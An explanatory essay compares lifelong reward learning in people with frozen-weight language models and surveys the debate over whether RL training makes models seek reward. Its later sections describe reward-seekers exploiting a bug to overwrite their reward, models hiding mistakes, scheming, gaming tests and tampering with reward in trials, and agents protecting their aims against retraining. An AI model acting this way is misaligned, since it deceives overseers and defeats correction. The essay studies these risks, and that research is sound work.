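# Lifelong learning in people and frozen weights in deployed AI models: what each means for reward-seeking

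## How brains and deployed networks learn, and when learning stops

Reinforcement learning is learning from reward. Behaviour becomes more likely when it brings more reward than usual and less likely when it brings less. Psychologists worked out the idea more than a century ago to explain how animals learn. Computer scientists later turned it into a family of algorithms, which AI developers now use to train large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots and coding assistants. Reward here means the signal that a learning process uses to strengthen or weaken behaviour. It is a number in a machine and a biological response in an animal, and it need not feel like anything.

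People keep receiving reward, and changing because of it, throughout their lives. Developers train most AI models, partly by reward, then stop and release them with frozen weights. The weights are the adjustable numbers that determine how the network responds. They no longer change after release, and the network receives no reward while it is in use.

This contrast bears on the AI safety question of whether a network trained with reward will come to seek reward for its own sake, even where that departs from what its users want. People are the best-known product of learning from reward, yet most do not make reward their main goal. They raise children, keep awkward promises and turn down easy pleasures. It is less clear what this implies about a network that learned from reward for a while and then stopped learning, and the answer depends on how brains and networks each learn.

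### Learning from reward

Every reinforcement learner has a policy, a rule for choosing actions. *Position* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026), which argues that AI systems should keep learning after release, defines a policy as a mapping from the agent's picture of its situation to probabilities over actions. For a language model, the situation is the text so far, and the action is the text it adds.

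One way to improve a policy is to keep a running estimate of what each action is worth. Take a person who faces four buttons, each paying a varying number of points. Call the estimate for one button V and the points it has just paid r. After each press the learner corrects the estimate:

V ← V + α(r − V)

The term in brackets is the prediction error, the reward received minus the reward expected. The learning rate α, a number between 0 and 1, sets what fraction of that error is added to the estimate. If the learner expected 50 points and received 70, the error is 20, and with α at 0.1 the estimate rises to 52. A second reward of 70 gives an error of 18 and raises the estimate to 53.8. If the first press had earned no points, the error would have been −50 and the estimate would have fallen to 45. The learner then favours the buttons with higher estimates but chooses with enough randomness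 to keep trying the others.

Over many presses, V becomes an average of past payouts in which older ones count for less. At α = 0.1, a payout from ten presses back counts about a third as much as the latest one. With a larger α, V tracks changes in the world better, but older payouts fade from the average sooner. In *The challenges of lifelong learning in biological and artificial systems*, Pisupati and Niv note that this link between fast learning and fast forgetting is a limit of standard reinforcement learning.

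Reward often comes late, as when a chess move pays off forty moves afterwards. Many algorithms therefore also credit an action with the prospects it opens up, and the prediction error becomes

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where V(s) is the value of the situation the learner has just left, V(s′) the value of the one it has entered, and γ a discount on later reward. An event that merely predicts reward now produces a positive error of its own, because V(s′) jumps when the event occurs.

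Developers usually train language models by a different route, the policy gradient. The training program lets the network act, looks at the reward, and changes the network's choice probabilities directly. One step looks like this:

θ ← θ + η(r − b) ∇ log π(a | s)

Here θ stands for all the weights, and π(a | s) is the probability that the network gives answer a in situation s. The ∇ term is the direction to change the weights to make that answer more probable. The step size is η, and b is a baseline, often the average reward for attempts at the same problem, so r − b plays the same role as the prediction error above. Suppose the network attempts a programming exercise eight times. Two attempts pass the tests and earn 1, and the rest earn 0, so the average is 0.25. Then r − b is 0.75 for each passing answer and −0.25 for each failing one, and the update changes the weights to make the passing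 answers more probable and the failing ones less probable, in proportion to those values.

The network does not have to receive r as an input during this procedure. The training program, which sits outside the network, uses r to decide which way to move the weights. A learner of the four-button kind, by contrast, has to keep an estimate of reward in order to choose at all. A network may still come to represent reward internally if doing so helps it score well, but the formula does not require it. The network does not need r to act either, so if the developer switches off the training program, the policy keeps running unchanged.

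### The brain's counterpart

Evidence that brains compute something like δ comes mainly from dopamine, a chemical messenger that small groups of cells in the midbrain release across wide areas of the brain. In the 1990s the neurophysiologist Wolfram Schultz and his colleagues recorded from these cells in monkeys while giving the animals drops of juice. An unexpected drop set off a burst of firing. Once a monkey had learned that a light came before the juice, the cells fired in a burst at the light and hardly responded to the juice. When the juice then failed to appear, firing fell below its resting rate at the moment the juice was due. In 1997 Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague pointed out that δ follows the same pattern. It is positive for an unexpected reward, near zero for a reward the learner fully expects, and negative when an expected reward doesn't come. Later work in rats provided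 evidence that dopamine firing causes learning. When researchers used light to switch dopamine cells on just as an expected reward arrived, the animals learned about cues they would otherwise have ignored.

A person's reward comes partly from their own body. Food rewards a hungry person much more than a full one, and pain punishes without anyone deciding that it should. The hypothalamus and brainstem, old structures at the base of the brain, generate much of this reward and punishment. Money and praise also reward people, but only because the brain has learned or evolved to respond to them. An AI model in training gets its reward from an external grader, such as a test suite, a panel of human raters or a second network trained to predict their ratings.

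Plasticity, the capacity of connections between neurons to change, varies over a lifetime. Experience changes some circuits most easily in childhood, which is one reason people who learn a language as adults tend to keep an accent, but plasticity continues throughout life. The brain also doesn't neatly separate short-term from long-term learning. The essay *What are the real problems of continual learning?* notes that synapses change on timescales from milliseconds to a lifetime, while a language model has a hard boundary between what it picks up from the text it is currently processing and what its weights hold.

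The brain also has ways of learning new things without erasing old ones. Pisupati and Niv explain several of them by supposing that people and animals sort experience into contexts and learn separately in each. In their example, a shopper knows the way to the cookies in a grocery store. The cookies are moved during building work, so the shopper learns a new route, but can still use the old one when the work is over. A learner with a single V per action would have to relearn the old route.

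Researchers disagree about how far this makes the brain a reinforcement learner, partly because they define the term differently. A broad definition covers anything that obeys the law of effect, Edward Thorndike's principle that actions with good outcomes tend to recur. The brain easily meets this definition, but so does a headless cockroach, which can learn to hold up a leg to avoid a shock. Many neuroscientists would object to the label if the term means the algorithms in current machine-learning textbooks, which maximise a discounted sum of rewards from the environment.

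In *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*, Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues collected more than 600,000 choices from 862 people playing the four-button game with payouts that drifted over time. They then tested how well different kinds of model predicted the choices of people left out of the training data. The best model built on the V update predicted 60.6% of choices correctly, compared with 25% for guessing. A general-purpose neural network with a memory of the whole game predicted 68.3% correctly.

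The researchers looked for what the simpler model lacked by relaxing its constraints one at a time. Allowing any update formula, while still keeping one running value per button, barely helped (60.8%). Giving the model the values of the buttons the player had not chosen raised the figure to 65.4%. It matched the general-purpose network only when it also had a separate memory of the game's history. One pattern in the choices shows why a running average falls short. People tended to stay with a button that had just paid more than the time before, as though the rise would continue. For the same latest payout, an averaging learner is more inclined to stay after a fall than after a rise, because the higher earlier payout raises its average.

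So one updated score per option holds too little information to account for human choices, even in a very simple game. The result is still consistent with the broader idea that people learn from reward, since players did learn from the points and scored above chance in nearly every round. Eckstein and colleagues also acknowledge that some of the network's advantage could come from picking up differences between players. And rounds of 150 button presses cannot show how decades of reward form what a person cares about, which is the part of human learning that matters most to the comparison with AI.

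### The life of a language model

A language model's training begins without reward. In pretraining, the developer has the network predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing and adjusts the weights to make the actual next piece more probable. The developer then trains the network on narrower material and has it imitate good examples. Reinforcement learning usually comes towards the end, when graders score whole answers or long stretches of work.

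Then the developer freezes the weights and releases the model. Users can easily miss this because the product may appear to learn. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* points out that telling a model in a chat that it did a good job has no effect on its weights. Many products keep notes about a user, which the model reads like any other document, and a model can adapt to the text of a conversation, but neither changes the weights. A user's approval may still affect another model if the developer collects it and trains that model on it. Eventually the developer releases a successor, built either from scratch or on an earlier model's weights, and later withdraws the old one.

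Behdin and colleagues call this practice "train-then-fix" and trace it back to TD-Gammon, a 1990s backgammon program that learned by playing against itself and then competed with its learning switched off. They think the practice is a mistake wherever a system still gets a usable measure of its own success, because the world is too large for any finite period of training to cover. They make an exception for checkers, where a program has solved the game and further learning could not improve its play.

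Developers of language models have practical reasons to freeze the weights. New training can overwrite old abilities (catastrophic forgetting), though the essay on continual learning argues that this affects large pretrained networks much less than small ones. A model that updated on every user's reaction would also be open to sabotage. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* calls routine weight updates a problem of trust as much as of tools, because an operator would have to detect poisoned data and undo bad changes. It predicts that such updates will be adopted first in high-volume work with clear feedback.

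Some companies keep training their AI systems on data from deployment. In 2021, the ride-hailing company Lyft introduced a system that matches drivers to riders and keeps learning from the results, though it is not a language model. The coding company Cursor has trained its autocomplete model, Tab, on whether programmers accept its suggestions, releasing a new version about every two hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes the same approach for Cursor's coding agent, Composer, with a new version as often as every five hours. The copy helping a programmer does not change as it works. Cursor gathers reactions from many users, computes an update, tests the result and then swaps in the new version.

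It is unclear whether that cycle is still running in December 2026. SpaceX completed its purchase of the company in August, according to Cursor (2026). *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported on 30 November that the product had since been renamed Grok Build.

Elsewhere, weight changes from live use are mostly still research. In *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026), Ye, Dong and colleagues propose a way to extract lessons from a model's use and train them into its weights. They say the usual practice leaves that experience entirely untapped. The paper *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (November 2026) describes experiments in which a model edits its own weights. Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, has started a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed to build agents that never stop learning.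 Sequoia Capital interviewed them in *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*.

| | A person | A typical released language model |
|---|---|---|
| When the weights change | Throughout life (synapses), more readily in childhood for some abilities | During training only |
| Where reward comes from | The person's own brain and body, responding to events | A grader of the developer's choosing, in training; nowhere, in use |
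| Whether copies pool experience | There are no copies; other people's experience arrives through speech, writing and example | In training, many parallel attempts feed one set of weights; in use, each copy's experience stays separate unless the developer collects it |
| What ends learning | Death, or severe damage to the brain | The developer's decision to stop training |

The third row has no human parallel. One of Composer's updates draws on billions of tokens (the small pieces of text that a model processes) from many users, so the reward behind it doesn't reflect any one person's working life.

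### Three claims about reward

Arguments about AI that are based on comparisons with people often conflate three claims. The first is that reward shaped the system in the past. The second is that reward still reaches the system and continues to change it. The third is that the system wants reward, meaning that it chooses actions because it expects them to bring reward, even when this makes it do the task worse.

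An engineer can establish the history from training records and check whether any reward arrives in use. Motive is much harder to establish, because an agent that wants reward and an agent that wants to do the task well behave alike as long as doing the task well earns the reward. For example, players in the button game earned £12 an hour whatever they scored, yet they still pursued points. They may have wanted the points, to do what the experimenters had asked, or to win, and their choices are consistent with all three.

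A system can go on pursuing what earned it reward after the reward has stopped. AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, had learned from reward, but its networks stayed fixed during the match and no reward reached them. It still picked its moves by their estimated chance of winning, which was what its training had rewarded. "It wanted reward" and "it wanted to win" describe its play equally well. A motive can also form before any reward for it. A person can long for a kind of prize they have never won, and pretraining exposes a language model to a great deal of text about scores and incentives before any grader has scored it.

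Reward shaped a frozen language model during training, but the model no longer receives any, and whether it seeks reward is an open question. Reward has also shaped people, who still receive it and sometimes seek it, since they do many things for money or applause. Because nearly everyone whom reward has shaped still receives it, watching a person who cares about something other than reward cannot show whether that concern comes from past reward or from the reward they continue to receive.

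## The view that lifelong reward teaches people to value things other than reward

Most people learn from reward all their lives and end up caring more about friends, children and dogs than about reward. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, thinks learning from reward normally has this result, and sees that as a reason to expect something similar from AI. *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues that reward shapes what a learner wants without automatically becoming what it wants. Turner counts an agent as a "reward optimizer" only if it reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. Such a person would rather get the brain's reward for eating pizza without eating it than eat the pizza without the reward.

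### What reward strengthens

Turner starts with someone who goes for pizza with friends after work. The first bite triggers reward in the brain. The brain then has to work out which earlier thoughts and decisions led to the reward, a problem called credit assignment, and it makes those more likely in similar situations. The person may have thought that it would be fun to see their friends and that the pizza shop was nearby, then decided to take out their wallet, lift the slice and bite. Many of these thoughts get some of the credit. None of them is about reward, so the person becomes more inclined to see friends and eat pizza, but no more inclined to pursue reward itself.

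If the person had instead been thinking "this pizza is going to be so rewarding", credit assignment would correctly pick out that thought too, and the person would act a little more often on the expectation of reward. Enough evenings like this could produce someone who cares about reward for its own sake. But Turner notes that the person would also have been thinking about the shop and the food, so reward would strengthen some of those thoughts as well.

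Turner and Quintin Pope extended this into a general account of human values. CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary by the research centre where Turner then worked, gives the example of a person whose friend smiles at them. The smile triggers reward, which strengthens whatever led to it, such as telling a joke or deciding to meet. Over time, this builds an influence on the person's decisions that becomes active in situations involving friends. Pope and Turner call such an influence a shard, and think human values consist of many shards.

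On this account, what a person learns to value depends on what they were thinking when the reward arrived, regardless of what caused it. Turner imagines captors who blindfold someone, convince them they are about to taste a lollipop, and then fake the taste by stimulating their tongue with electricity. The victim might like lollipops more afterward, but would not have learned to value electric currents.

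Turner applies the same reasoning to a robot that a person trains by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a can. While the robot works, its network is processing the room, the trash and the can, so each press strengthens routines for spotting trash, grabbing it and dropping it in. Later the robot learns how its training works and sees that it could press the button itself. It can predict that doing so would make it more likely to press the button again. Turner asks why it would want that, since training has strengthened its responses to trash and pressing the button puts no trash in the can. Pope added that the robot might still want control of the button to stop anyone from changing its aims, but it would then be seeking power, not reward.

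However, the robot might have thought early on that putting trash away leads to reward, and reward would then have strengthened that thought. Turner answered that if the room had blue walls, the robot might equally have thought that putting trash away leads to blue walls, and he saw no reason to expect either thought. The comparison is weak because a developer can move the robot to a room with white walls, but reward is always present when it strengthens anything.

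A footnote in Turner's 2022 essay complicates the human case. He guesses that most people, unless very hungry, would choose the pleasure of pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure. He does not think pleasure is the same as the brain's reward signal, but it may be the closest thing to reward that a person can recognise and choose. If so, many people come close to passing his test for a reward optimizer when the choice is about pizza, even if they would not when it is about their children. Turner accepts that some people care about reward for its own sake, but he expects it to be a secondary motive in most intelligent learners.

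In 2023 he added a note limiting the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which have no built-in planning. This limit fits the way developers usually train language models better than it fits people, who plan and whose brains appear to predict reward. The pizza example therefore involves a learner outside the essay's stated scope. *When is reward ever the optimization target?*, a question posted on the forum LessWrong, reports that the pseudonymous writer Gwern went further and argued that reward is the target for a broad range of RL algorithms. One of his reasons was that even a simple training method can produce a network that learns to pursue reward.

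### How far people count as evidence

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the training of language models on human ratings, doubted that people tell us much here. He argued in a comment on the essay that brains do a great deal besides searching for behaviour that earns reward, and that these other processes strongly affect what people want. A theory in which reward produces every human desire, he thought, does badly at explaining the fear of death or the details of what parents want for their children. (He also argued that training selects for reward-directed thinking because it scores better, but this objection does not depend on that.)

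Turner replied that he had never claimed people were pure reward learners. He added that complicated behaviour need not come from a complicated learning rule, since GPT-3, an early large language model, is far more complex than the process that trained it. Steve Byrnes, who studies brain-like AI, questioned what "pure" could mean, since engineers call a program an RL agent even if one part learns to predict events and other parts do not learn at all. Byrnes would still have softened Turner's conclusion from "the agent won't try to maximize reward" to "the agent won't necessarily" do so.

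In a separate discussion, Christiano and Turner put numbers on their disagreement. Both accepted that people care about the outside world. How strongly this supports Turner depends on how much likelier it is if he is right about reward learners than if he is wrong:

P(people care about the world | reward learners mostly care about other things) ÷ P(people care about the world | reward learners usually care about reward)

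Christiano thought the second probability was fairly high, because evolution could have selected an unusual kind of reward learning for people and added other mechanisms to it. If that probability is 80%, the ratio can be at most 1 ÷ 0.8, or 1.25. Someone who began with 50% confidence in Turner's view should then end with no more than 56%. Christiano thought the actual shift in confidence was smaller still, given how much brains and neural networks differ. Turner put the second probability at about 20%, which allows a ratio of up to 5 and a final confidence of up to 83%.

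Turner's reason was that evolution might have had little to correct, because an ancestor who cared only about the good feeling of keeping a son safe would mostly have kept him safe. Another commenter asked whether such a parent would die for the child. Turner thought probably not, and took this as modest evidence against his own position.

Neither figure is based on a measurement, but the exchange suggests which human motives make good evidence. Love for one's children is a poor example for Turner, since evolution would have favored it directly, whatever the mechanism. Devotion to a football club or a stamp collection supports him better, because both are too recent for evolution to have built in an attachment to them specifically.

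### Avoiding a reward that would change one's aims

Turner also argues that agents that can foresee how reward will change them can avoid changes that conflict with their present aims. Mathematicians have proved that some RL algorithms eventually find the behaviour that earns the most reward. One of these, value iteration, passes the value of a rewarding situation back to the situations that lead to it. If a drug on the other side of the world were rewarding enough, an agent using this algorithm would eventually travel to get it. But such proofs require the algorithm to take every option into account, which in practice usually means trying them all. A real agent that tried everything would soon die, so it has to choose what to try, and its present aims guide the choice. Turner thinks this is why people rarely wirehead, or take direct control of their own reward signal. Someone who loves their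 dogs can foresee that wireheading would make them stop caring about the dogs, so they choose not to do it.

In reply to Christiano, he gave the example of an agent that has learned to value raspberries after receiving a reward of 1 for getting one. A new task offers a reward of 100 for getting a blueberry at the end of a maze. The agent understands its own training well enough to predict that getting the blueberry would make it seek blueberries in future and collect fewer raspberries. Because it currently values raspberries, it stays out of the maze and never has the experience that would change what it values.

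The mathematics of the policy gradient supports him up to a point. Let p be the probability that the agent enters the maze and gets the blueberry instead of taking a raspberry. The average push that training gives towards the maze is then proportional to

p(1 − p)(100 − 1)

At p = 0.5 this comes to about 25. At p = 0.01 it is just under 1, and at p = 0 it is zero, however large the blueberry's reward. To avoid these updates, the agent has to keep p almost exactly at zero. If it enters the maze once in 10,000 attempts, the average push is tiny, but in a million attempts it can expect to get the blueberry about 100 times, and each of those updates is large. A network in training can make that many attempts, and developers often add randomness so that it tries unusual things. A person, by contrast, has only one life and can decline to try heroin.

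A tempting reward is also easier to avoid if it is confined to one place. Lukas Finnveden, another commenter on Turner's essay, pointed out that an AI trained on human ratings can almost always score slightly higher by working out what will please the rater. Reward and the task then differ in every episode, so the AI can't avoid the temptation by staying out of a single maze. Byrnes replied that other features of the training method could outweigh a small advantage in reward. People face a similar problem with praise, which is much harder to avoid than cocaine.

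Jacob Cannell objected to the raspberry agent. He argued that an agent needs a model of the future to predict how a reward will change it, and that an agent with such a model can also predict the reward. He called having one ability without the other bizarre, and expected any sensible agent of this kind to take the blueberry unless something else weighed against it. He bet that EfficientZero, a program that plans with a learned model, would take it. Cannell agreed that people often avoid drugs in something like the way Turner describes. He thought they do so because pleasure is only one part of what they want, and because their long-term planning mostly serves to gain power over their future, which drugs tend to reduce.

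Turner answered that people understood vices long before they knew about reward circuits, because they noticed that indulging a vice once made them more likely to do it again. An agent can similarly foresee a change in its own habits without aiming at reward. He added that he expected AI systems to care about reward to some extent, and that he couldn't say how capable an agent would have to be before it avoided the blueberry.

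They disagree about what the agent uses its predictions for. EfficientZero is designed to choose plans by their expected reward, so Cannell would probably win his bet. Policy-gradient training has no such built-in rule, so a network that learns to plan through it could plan to get raspberries rather than reward. Neither reported running the experiment.

People may also refuse drugs for a reason that does not support Turner's argument. A commenter on his later essay, *2025 era reward hacking does not show that reward is the optimization target* (Turner, 2025), suggested that people avoid drugs mainly because drugs are a bad way to get reward, and that many would try wireheading if it worked reliably. Someone who wanted to protect their love of dogs would turn down cocaine, and so would someone who wanted as much reward as possible over a lifetime. Refusing drugs is therefore weak evidence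 about which of these two people most of us resemble.

People may sometimes resist the pull of a reward without having foreseen it. In *peligrietzer's shortform*, peligrietzer describes taking ketamine before studying maths and afterwards feeling disinclined to do it again. The drug had reinforced the choice, but the experience had also taught them that the choice had consequences they already cared about avoiding. They suggest that people can often try something without it taking over their behaviour, because a single reward usually changes behaviour only a little. This is one person's report about one drug, and a larger reward or a faster learning rate would leave less opportunity to reconsider.

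### The same agent with frozen weights

Turner's agents stay away from the blueberry and the button because a reward would change them. Reward cannot change a frozen model. Suppose that training has left the trash robot with a strong wish to tidy and a weak wish for reward, which is roughly the mixture Turner expects. Let u be the value it places on the reward from one press of the button. Let c be the tidying it would miss while pressing, and L the tidying that its altered later self would neglect, both on the same scale as u. If the robot is still learning, it has reason to press only when

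u > c + L

L covers the rest of the robot's working life, while c covers a few seconds. With frozen weights, L is zero and the condition becomes u > c, so a wish for reward that was too weak to matter during training could determine what the robot does after release.

Freezing the weights also stops a press of the button from strengthening the habit of pressing it, so one press does not lead towards addiction. A robot with no wish for reward still has no reason to press, because u is zero. Deployed systems will often have no button. One commenter on Turner's 2025 essay said that there is presumably no reward signal to overwrite in deployment, but when another commenter raised continual learning, the first accepted that later systems may well have one.

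The inequality assumes that the robot works out the consequences afresh each time. If its avoidance has become a habit, freezing the weights preserves the habit. Likewise, a person who has avoided alcohol for years may turn down a drink they know could do them no harm. The inequality also assumes that the robot knows it is frozen. If it believes that the developer may train it further on records of its work, it still has some reason to protect its aims.

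Even during training, a language model differs from Turner's drug-avoiding person because its weights usually change only after an episode has ended, whereas people change while they act. One commenter on the 2022 essay noticed that *Risks from Learned Optimization*, a 2019 paper on how trained systems can develop their own aims, seems to predict the opposite choice in the raspberry case. By that paper's reasoning, an agent that wants raspberries should take the blueberry so that it scores well and training doesn't change its aim.

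The reply was that the two predictions concern different kinds of learning. Avoidance makes sense for an agent that learns continuously, as people do within a lifetime, and taking the blueberry does when training acts on the whole policy after each episode, much as evolution acts on whole animals. An agent trained in the second way might pursue reward for the sake of something else, in which case people's avoidance of drugs would be a poor guide to its behaviour.

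Turner has proposed relying on avoidance to keep an AI's aims stable. His training plan in *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (Turner, 2022) is to get an AI to value diamonds early on, then keep it valuing them until it is capable enough to manage changes in its own values. A developer who freezes the weights prevents those changes without needing the AI to cooperate, but freezing preserves bad aims as well as good ones. Byrnes similarly worried that agents that protect themselves might lock in their values before those values were what the programmers wanted.

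The argument from pizza and trash does not depend on whether learning continues, because a frozen model keeps what reward strengthened during training, whether that was tidying or making plans to get reward.

### What pretraining changes

In his 2025 essay, Turner withdrew one of his reasons for doubting that language models would come to seek reward. He had assumed that reward could become a system's main goal only if the system thought about reward early in RL, and that it would know nothing about reward at that stage. This seems to fit people, who come to value their friends long before they learn that the brain has a reward system. But a language model has already read about reward in pretraining, so it can think about reward in its first RL episodes, and reward can strengthen those thoughts. Turner wrote that he had not realised this in 2022, although he had noted in the original essay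 that he had not yet tried to analyse the effect of pretraining.

Turner's account of how reward works still stands, but it now predicts something different for language models. A model may start RL already thinking about reward, like the diner who thinks about how rewarding the pizza will be. Whether it becomes a reward-seeker then depends on how often it has such thoughts during training and how strongly they are reinforced. Nobody can settle that by reasoning about RL in general. Turner gave two other reasons why he had come to think reward optimisation more likely. Models may absorb the stereotype that clever AIs pursue reward and then act it out, and developers could probably train a model to put reward first if they chose to.

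Children start learning from reward before they have any concept of it, whereas language models already have the concept when reward training begins. This weakens the comparison with people whether or not a model's weights are frozen. The difference is smaller if the human equivalent of a grader's score is praise or pocket money, which children understand quite early, but by then they have already had years of being fed, comforted and played with.

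Turner still predicts that ordinary RL will not by itself produce a system that mainly wants reward. He distinguishes wanting reward from specification gaming, in which a model finds an unintended way to score well, for instance by writing the expected test answers into its code. He argues that nearly all the reward hacking observed by 2025 was specification gaming. He also cites an experiment in which Anthropic led its model Claude by stages towards editing its own reward function, which by his count Claude did in 8 of 33,000 trials. This is good evidence that the model rarely tampered with its reward, but much weaker evidence about why it chose its other actions because, as Turner acknowledges, different motives can produce identical behaviour.

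He has said he would be proved wrong if researchers published a case in which a system, after standard RL, chose reward over the task more than 70% of the time across varied tasks, and did so by trying to influence the reward signal itself. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) found that versions of OpenAI's o3 from later in an RL run sided more with what they believed their grader rewarded. This is the nearest result so far, but it falls short because it involved no tampering with the reward signal.

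## The view that training builds reward-seeking into a network and freezing keeps it there

Turner asks which of the preceding thoughts a reward will strengthen. Other researchers start by asking what earns the highest score. Paul Christiano, in the same comment where he doubted the human evidence, argued that a system that understands the world well will usually score higher by choosing whatever it expects to earn reward than by trying to do the task. He therefore expected training to select for reward-seeking over time. If he is right, freezing the weights at the end of training also preserves whatever reward-seeking has built up in them.

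### Why reward-seeking might score better

Two hypothetical policies attempt 1,000 programming exercises. The first tries to write the program the user asked for, and the second tries to write whatever the tests will accept. On 950 exercises the tests accept correct programs, and both policies pass. On the other 50 the tests contain a mistake and reject correct programs, so the first policy scores 950 overall and the second scores 1,000.

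The advantage depends on predicting the grader well. A policy that guesses wrongly about what the tests check can do worse than one that simply writes good code, which is why Christiano's argument concerns systems that understand their situation. The advantage also shrinks as developers repair their tests, but repairs never turn it into a disadvantage. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues point out in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), the full paper on their o3 experiment, that a policy that correctly predicts its grader still earns high reward when the grader is faultless, so training does not weaken it.

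Biologists have a formula for selection of this kind. George Price published it in 1970 to describe how natural selection changes the frequency of genes, and *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies it to language models, to track traits that spread during training although the reward function does not target them. In its usual form it reads

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w Δz) / w̄

Let z be 1 if an attempt contains reasoning about the grader and 0 if it doesn't, and let w be how strongly training reinforces the attempt. Bars mark averages. The covariance term is positive when attempts with this reasoning get more reinforcement than attempts without it. The other term covers every change in the frequency of this reasoning that does not come from selection.

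Suppose a model reasons about the grader in 10 of 100 attempts and succeeds in 6 of those, while it succeeds in 36 of the other 90. If training copied attempts in proportion to their reward, 6 of every 42 copies would include reasoning about the grader, and the trait would rise from 10% to about 14% in one round. If none of the 100 attempts included such reasoning, the covariance would be zero and selection could not make the trait more common, however useful it would have been. Pretraining makes a complete absence unlikely, as Turner recognised in 2025. Christiano did not expect a low starting rate to be much of an obstacle. He drew a comparison with GPT-3, which presumably began by tracking which words occur together and still came to use their meanings.

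There is some evidence that thinking about the grader helps a model score higher. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's tests of Claude Fable 5. When researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of a grader, its behaviour changed and its training reward fell. This shows that the model was using the representation, though a model that had never relied on it might have learned to score just as well.

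### One goal or many habits

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who has studied how AI systems might game their training, described what has become the standard picture of a reward-seeker, an AI that wants reward on the current episode. Alex Mallen's Redwood Research essay *Fitness-Seekers* defines an episode as the set of actions that share reward with the current one, which need not match a conversation. If a developer has a model write code and then check it for mistakes, and scores the two tasks separately, the writing and the checking are two episodes. A model that cared only about the current episode would have no reason to hide its earlier mistakes while checking.

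Such a model would also take control of the reward if it could. In Mallen's example, it finds a bug that lets it overwrite the number that training uses to update its weights. It exploits the bug even if its program fails the tests and the score in the developer's logs stays low. The harm this motive could do depends partly on how long the model thinks the episode lasts. A model that gets its score after one short exercise has little time for anything drastic.

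Mallen thinks the case for this motive applies equally well to several others. He calls the family fitness-seekers, because they aim at what lets a motive survive training and influence the deployed model, or at something closely tied to that. One of them cares about return, the discounted sum of rewards from the current action onwards:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the immediate reward, r₁ the next one, and so on. Basic policy-gradient training reinforces each action in proportion to its return. Language models usually get a single score at the end of an episode, so without discounting, every action in the episode has the same return. A model that seeks return for each action then behaves exactly like one that seeks reward for the episode, and training on such episodes cannot favour either. Mallen thinks the return-seeker might be safer, because a single action gives it little opportunity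 to take control of anything.

Another kind of fitness-seeker wants to influence what the deployed model does, and will give up reward to get that influence. To distinguish it from an ordinary reward-seeker, Mallen suggests that the developer give the model real control over its own training inside a sealed computer and tell it so. A model that cares only about current reward should set its reward to the maximum, even if it knows the developer may then refuse to release it, while a model that wants to be released should behave well. The test works only if the model believes the developer, and training against bad results may teach the model to distrust the offer.

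The main reason to expect training to produce goals like these is their generality. Working out what the grader rewards applies to every exercise, so training reinforces that habit throughout, whereas it reinforces a habit like checking for an empty list only in exercises where lists can be empty. Scheming, in which a model seeks reward only to protect some long-term aim of its own, is also reinforced throughout training. But a schemer must also keep checking whether reward still serves that aim. Mallen expects that this extra reasoning may fade or never develop, because it never improves the model's score in training.

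The main objection is that a collection of narrower habits could score just as well as reward-seeking. Mallen accepts this in the behavioural selection model, which he developed with Buck Shlegeris to explain how training shapes motives. In that model, such "kludges" are as fit as reward-seekers or schemers if the habits together produce the best-scoring behaviour. Turner's shards would be one such collection. When several motives earn the same score, the outcome depends on which of them training finds and strengthens most easily. Mallen thinks it far from certain that fitness-seekers will arise. Developers can also make well-meaning motives more competitive, for example by telling a model during training that exploiting a faulty test is acceptable in that exercise. A model that wants to follow instructions can then exploit the test too, so it loses no reward.

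### How varied training could tip the balance

*Physics of RL*, an essay built around a small mathematical model, asks when reward-seeking would beat a collection of habits. At the extreme, a network could memorise a good action for every situation in training and never represent reward at all. The essay treats training as a set of environments, such as different kinds of programming exercise. In each one, the average reward is

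R = p·x + (1 − p)·y

where p is the probability that an attempt involves reasoning about reward, x is the average reward of such attempts, and y is the average reward of all the others. The difference x − y is the skill gap. Training can change all three quantities.

The model assumes that p starts very low and that a network can in principle reach a perfect score with or without thinking about reward. Each skill improves faster the more often the network uses it, and improvement in one environment can carry over to others, especially similar ones. The model also assumes that getting better at the task without thinking about reward does not help attempts that involve such thinking. The essay admits that this last assumption is probably unrealistic.

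At first, almost every attempt practises the ordinary skill, y. If y rises quickly, it closes the gap while p is still tiny, and training stops favouring reward-seeking. If y rises slowly, p has time to grow, and reward-seeking gets more practice as it does. Reward-seeking can also win without an early advantage if x improves fast enough to overtake y soon.

Adding environments favours reward-seeking when it carries over between them and ordinary skills do not. Suppose that every environment passes a tenth of its push towards reward-seeking to each of the others. With 100 environments, the push in each one is 1 + 99 × 0.1, or 10.9 times what it would be alone, while y improves no faster. Variety could also favour reward-seeking on a fixed budget. If a developer spreads 10,000 attempts over 100 environments instead of 10, a habit that works in only one of them gets 100 attempts of practice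 instead of 1,000, while a strategy that works everywhere can still be practised in all 10,000. The essay uses the term "critical diversity" for the smallest number of environments at which reward-seeking wins. A lower starting p raises this number, and the relationship is close to a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales. Each tenfold reduction in the starting p therefore multiplies the required number of environments by roughly the same factor, so enough variety can overcome a low starting rate. Simulations with up to 10,000 environments, each with its own starting values and learning rates, followed the same pattern.

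The pattern depends on the assumptions, and commenters on the essay challenged some of them. One wanted the model to account for the difficulty of learning to seek reward. Reward-seeking may rely on ordinary skill in each environment, since an AI has to be able to program before it can write what a grader wants. If so, improving the ordinary skill directly may be easier than learning to seek reward. The same commenter observed that arithmetic also carries over to many environments and has nothing to do with seeking reward.

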